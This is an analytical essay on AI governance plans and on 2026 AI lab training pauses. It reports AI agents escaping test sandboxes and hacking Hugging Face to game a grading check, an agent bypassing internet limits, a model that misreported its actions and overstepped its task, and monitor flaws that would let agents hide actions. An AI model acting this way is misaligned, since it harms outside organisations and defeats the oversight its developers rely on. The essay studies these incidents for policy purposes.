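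Kokotajlo uses a story about the Battle of Midway to show why plans need an opponent who tries to break them, but the story also counts against his own scenario. Before the battle in 1942, Japanese officers rehearsed their attack, and the officer playing the Americans surprised their fleet from the north and wrecked it. They dismissed the result because they believed the real Americans didn't know they were coming. *AI 2040* imagines China resisting when it has reason to, but rules out resistance from Washington in advance. Kokotajlo hopes other people will turn such scenarios into war games, and somebody in those games should play a hostile Congress.

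Friedman would start with narrower steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for particular dangers and inspections of declared civilian data centres. These require less of each government, but they would restrain AI very little at first, so they suit a world with more time than AI 2040 expects.

### Why the government doesn't seize the companies

A commenter under the project's announcement expects an alarmed government to choose something simpler, such as using the Defense Production Act to take over the AI companies. By 2028 many voters dislike those companies, both candidates are trying out dramatic ideas, and the one with the simplest solution has an advantage. The commenter points out that Americans have taken drastic political measures before, such as banning alcohol, and doubts that a government convinced of the dangers of superintelligence would leave it in private hands while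 negotiating with China.

AI 2040 considers something close to this in Plan B, where the president merges the leading projects, but it doesn't combine a government takeover with a deal. A government that owned the companies could order them to stop or to go faster, and it might find it easier to admit inspectors.

Kokotajlo wants to avoid a government takeover because one person would then control all the most powerful AI. He regards several leading companies in a single country as a potential monopoly, because the government could nationalise them at any time. Plan A is meant to prevent this by helping companies in other countries catch up. But catching up takes years, and the political pressure for a takeover would be greatest in 2028 and 2029, before this help had begun, so the commenter has found a real gap in the plan.

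### Having a plan before the crisis

AI 2040: Plan A is compatible with much of this criticism because it never claims that its plan is likely. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen. He gave Alexander another reason for publishing the plan, which is that it should serve as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a retraining programme, voters can ask where the proposal leads and whether the result would be at least as good as Plan A.

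Alexander's own argument comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who said that real political change happens only in a crisis and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. This partly answers the complaint about an awakening, because nobody needs to know in advance what will alarm a president as long as the president can find a workable plan when it happens.

Some of the preparation would also let a deal work sooner. Monitoring devices that took eighteen months to develop would be ready on the first day of a deal if engineers started now. 80,000 Hours reports that the initial hardware would cost only single-digit billions of dollars. A government could pay for it without believing that superintelligence was close.

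Milton Friedman's argument also applies equally to every other plan. A frightened president would find proposals for an American superintelligence project and for sabotaging China too. Officials already know how to buy data centres and carry out cyberattacks, but they have never run an inspection scheme for AI chips. Unless somebody builds and tests one first, officials in a crisis may choose the plans that require fewer new institutions.

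### Revisions since July 2026

By August, Kokotajlo regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He told Lawfare that serious domestic regulation should probably come first. Many Americans want it whatever China does, and China would be more likely to agree to rules the United States already follows. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he added that Chinese companies make progress largely by building on American work, so slowing the United States would slow China too. One measure he suggests is requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development.

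If he is right, the first slowdown needs a much smaller trigger than the one in the scenario. Congress could pass such a limit after an incident at home, without waiting for a president who trusts inspections or a Chinese government that accepts them. AI 2040 also gives domestic regulation better odds, 8–25% for Plan C+ compared with 3–15% for Plan A. Regulation alone would gain much less time, so it helps most as a step towards a deal. Opponents will say that China would catch up, and whether it would depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American research.

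Kokotajlo also thought Richard Ngo, another critic, might be right that the scenario reinforces the idea of a race with China. The scenario used that idea because policymakers in Washington already think in those terms. Ngo would rather tell them that nobody can win a race in which the winner loses control of its AI. A president would need to believe something close to that before preferring a deal.

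The project published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August and a one-page summary for policymakers in September. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, the day of the Senate hearing on AI agents.

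## What prompted real pauses in 2026

Kokotajlo's revised plan would start with rules that Congress could pass after an incident in the United States. Such an incident happened in July 2026, and AI companies then paused some of their own work. The five questions also apply to these pauses, though the answers come from real events instead of an author's story.

In all four cases, the company made the decision itself.

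| Company and date | Signal | What stopped | For how long | What restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Its agents broke into Hugging Face, then tests suggested that its Astra model was dangerously good at hacking | Some training of models meant for release, and the largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second | Both, under stricter controls |
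| Anthropic, August | Probably its own models' breaches of three organisations | External cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training | Several weeks | The training |
| OpenAI, 20 September | An agent in training got past limits on internet access | All training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Training without internet access, except for the model involved |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Internal tests found GPT-6.1 Astra more deceptive than its predecessor | The planned October release | Open-ended | Work on the underlying model continues |

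### After the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but staff decided on 27 June that the evaluation did not need to stop. About two weeks later, agents taking tests of hacking ability escaped from the test environment and carried out the attack. A pause in June would have been evidence-driven and might have prevented it.

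Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It said an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire attack, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported on 20 July. The agents accessed some internal datasets and obtained service credentials. Hugging Face initially found no changes to public models or users' datasets, according to ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team. The company replaced the affected credentials and reported the attack to the police and other authorities, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's models had also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), which does not name them.

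The agents were apparently trying to get a good score. OpenAI attributed the attack to their attempts to complete the tests. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that three outside investigators reached a similar conclusion, finding that the agents had broken in to learn about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran. The investigators were Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, unpaid, and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had the right to redact their report, but they stated that it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

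OpenAI also found evidence that its training may have reinforced some of this behaviour. So the incident did involve misalignment, though nothing like U3's hidden ambitions in Clymer's story.

OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It checked each kind of work separately before letting that work resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well.) The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026).

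The same post gives a second reason for slowing down. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns.

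The two-week halt is crisis-driven, since OpenAI paused to repair the defences that had failed in July. The longer hold has mixed causes, because the tests of Astra would have justified caution even without the break-in. OpenAI stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has an obvious interest in describing a forced repair as planned, but the Astra results make its claim partly believable.

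OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and announced that it would release the model soon, with limits on access to its strongest hacking abilities (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). By then OpenAI believed its safeguards were good enough, and the stronger evidence that Astra was dangerous did not lead to a longer pause.

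### Anthropic's quieter pause

Anadolu Agency reported in July that several Anthropic models, including Mythos 5, had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own cyber tests, most of them by Mythos 5.

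On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. The next day, Kahn's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) listed this as a temporary pause in some training. If most of those weeks had passed by 31 August, the pause was already under way when Anthropic made its claim about guardrails.

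If the breaches prompted Anthropic's pause, it was crisis-driven, like OpenAI's. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities outran its ability to control them, but withdrew that promise in February. Before the July break-in, it had also called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Dropping the promise evidently didn't rule out a small pause. But the promise had covered a much more expensive one, and the events of August didn't test whether Anthropic would accept that.

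### The wider pause in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent on a training task that involved searching for information got past the limits on its internet access and asked a public chatbot questions. This did far less harm than the July attack, but OpenAI responded with a broader pause.

OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training was safe, assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption turned out to be false, which cast doubt on other runs that depended on it. OpenAI therefore stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

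The pause counts as crisis-driven under the definition used here because the incident was a near miss. It is a borderline case, though, because OpenAI's managers were reacting to what they learned about their controls, much as they might have reacted to a bad test result.

OpenAI also acted much faster in September than in July, when it took about a week to learn what its agents had done. In September, someone stopped the run about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged an alert. OpenAI had intended the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, staff were unsure whether to stop it. Under the procedure OpenAI had described in August, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. If the September alert was top-priority, they took five times as long as the procedure allows.

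OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported. OpenAI described the restart publicly on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. During the pause, it had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including some that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed them before resuming training.

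OpenAI resumed training after the September pause, but without live internet access. It plans to keep this restriction until better safeguards justify a change. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* pointed out that OpenAI hasn't explained how much better the safeguards must be. OpenAI also abandoned the model that had got past the limits. The reward signal in its training had already penalised that behaviour correctly, so OpenAI couldn't fix the problem by adding a missing penalty.

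Outside checks on OpenAI's repairs were limited. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

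### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest evidence-driven case. On 28 September, the company announced that it had shelved the model's planned October release. In internal tests, the model did not always report accurately what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond its task without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

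The model was better than GPT-6 Astra at handling complex jobs on its own and less likely to leave them unfinished. These strengths may be connected to its faults. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. An agent that works harder to get past a software error may also work harder to get past a deliberate restriction.

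The evidence was easier to act on than the memo about Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, because nobody had to prove that the new model was plotting anything. OpenAI had a release standard and an earlier model to compare it with, and it did worse than that model in two safety evaluations (The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

OpenAI also had fairly little to lose by waiting. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so its customers already had something new. The decision affected a product more than the research behind it. OpenAI treated the case as separate from the September pause and hoped to reuse the base model in later versions of GPT-6, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*.

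The results also bear on Barak's suggestion that developers should watch whether misalignment rises or falls from one model to the next. OpenAI had built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, with tempting opportunities to break into surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original evaluation, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but within a month it had a successor that was worse in some respects. The tests were too different to use for calculating Barak's factor *r*.

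### How much the companies gave up

OpenAI's two halts to training lasted 25 days together. Kokotajlo puts the American lead over China at about six months, so even a complete stop for that long would have used up only about a seventh of it:

**25 days ÷ 182 days ≈ 14%**

The pauses set the two companies back less than it seemed, because smaller-scale training continued in August. Axios reported that month that "neither is stopping".

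The new precautions may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. The company estimated that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do, and it will need that power for as long as the monitoring continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow the release of models. A safety advisory group may review decisions to move a model to the next stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both bodies belong to OpenAI or the foundation, so an outsider who thought that training had resumed too early would have no vote.

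### Washington and Beijing respond

OpenAI voluntarily told the American government about its plan to delay Astra. The main federal arrangement was also voluntary. An executive order that President Trump signed before the July break-in let companies choose whether to give the government early access to their models for testing. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later visited Congress to preview a new model, a reporter asked whether the Hugging Face attack had come up. He answered "not really", according to an account that the blogger thezvi passed on in *AI #179 Part 2*.

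On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. An auditor could make it harder for a company to overlook a sign like the one in June. But the accord left the decision to pause with the companies, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

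The United States and China went a little further. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Officials had already discussed AI during trade talks shortly before the summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), so the agreement wasn't a sudden reaction to one event.

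On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said most of this work still lay ahead. He expected Trump and Xi to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit on 18 and 19 November, and the two sides to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

An incident channel could still be useful, because a quick call might persuade Beijing that a break-in by a company's agents wasn't a government attack. But unlike the 2029 deal in *AI 2040*, the agreement doesn't require either country to stop training anything. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

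### Whether July was a warning shot that worked

The Hugging Face attack showed that a company could lose control of its agents. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and said it "might be the last one we get".

Warnings continued after July with the September incident, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These cases don't refute the investigator's claim, which was about major warnings. Christiano's worry about fixing small failures still applies. OpenAI's new controls are meant to stop another clumsy attack and probably would, but a later model that got past them might also be better at hiding the attack.

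People also disagree about how much the July attack changed. Soon afterwards, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.) Later, 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* said the attack had caused international concern, but argued that it still hadn't received the attention it deserved.

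There is more evidence of a response among people who work on AI. About 1,337 employees of the major Western companies signed the petition asking for help in pacing AI progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, introduced it with the line "After the warning shots come the pleas". However, the blog post *AI #185* attributes much of the change in public debate to the September resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. According to the post, a few people had already begun to admit that they feared AI might kill everyone, and his warning led many more to do so.

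The attack clearly prompted OpenAI to stop some research runs at once and spend weeks rebuilding its defences. Its effect on other companies and on governments is harder to isolate, because the Astra results, Anthropic's own breaches and Coxon's resignation all came within two months of it. Any assessment also depends on what people hoped for, since security improved at one company, but by the end of September there was still no law that could stop dangerous training.

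### From 11 days to a race for superintelligence

Several bleak scenarios assume that a company with rivals close behind won't stop. OpenAI did stop, twice, and then withheld a stronger model, so the assumption is too simple for AI at the level of 2026. It could still hold later, when a pause costs more. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so the September pause would have cost its makers

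**11 days ÷ 7 days per year of progress ≈ 1.6 years of progress**

A director could accept the first cost without hesitation and refuse the second.

Making a superintelligence safe would also require different repairs. OpenAI could use its pauses to cut off internet access and expand its monitoring because engineers can do both in days or weeks. But nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence want what its developers intend, and 11 days would barely be enough time to begin working on the problem. Once isolated computers and human monitors can no longer contain the models, a company would need a much longer pause to reach the same degree of safety.

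The public record also consists mostly of cases in which somebody noticed a problem and a company chose to disclose it. OpenAI disclosed the warning signs from before July only after its agents had attacked another company and investigators had reviewed the records. If staff at any company dismissed a similar sign and nothing happened afterwards, outsiders would probably never hear of it. Outsiders would therefore see too few of the ignored warnings that the scenarios describe, and would probably overestimate how often real warnings lead to a pause.
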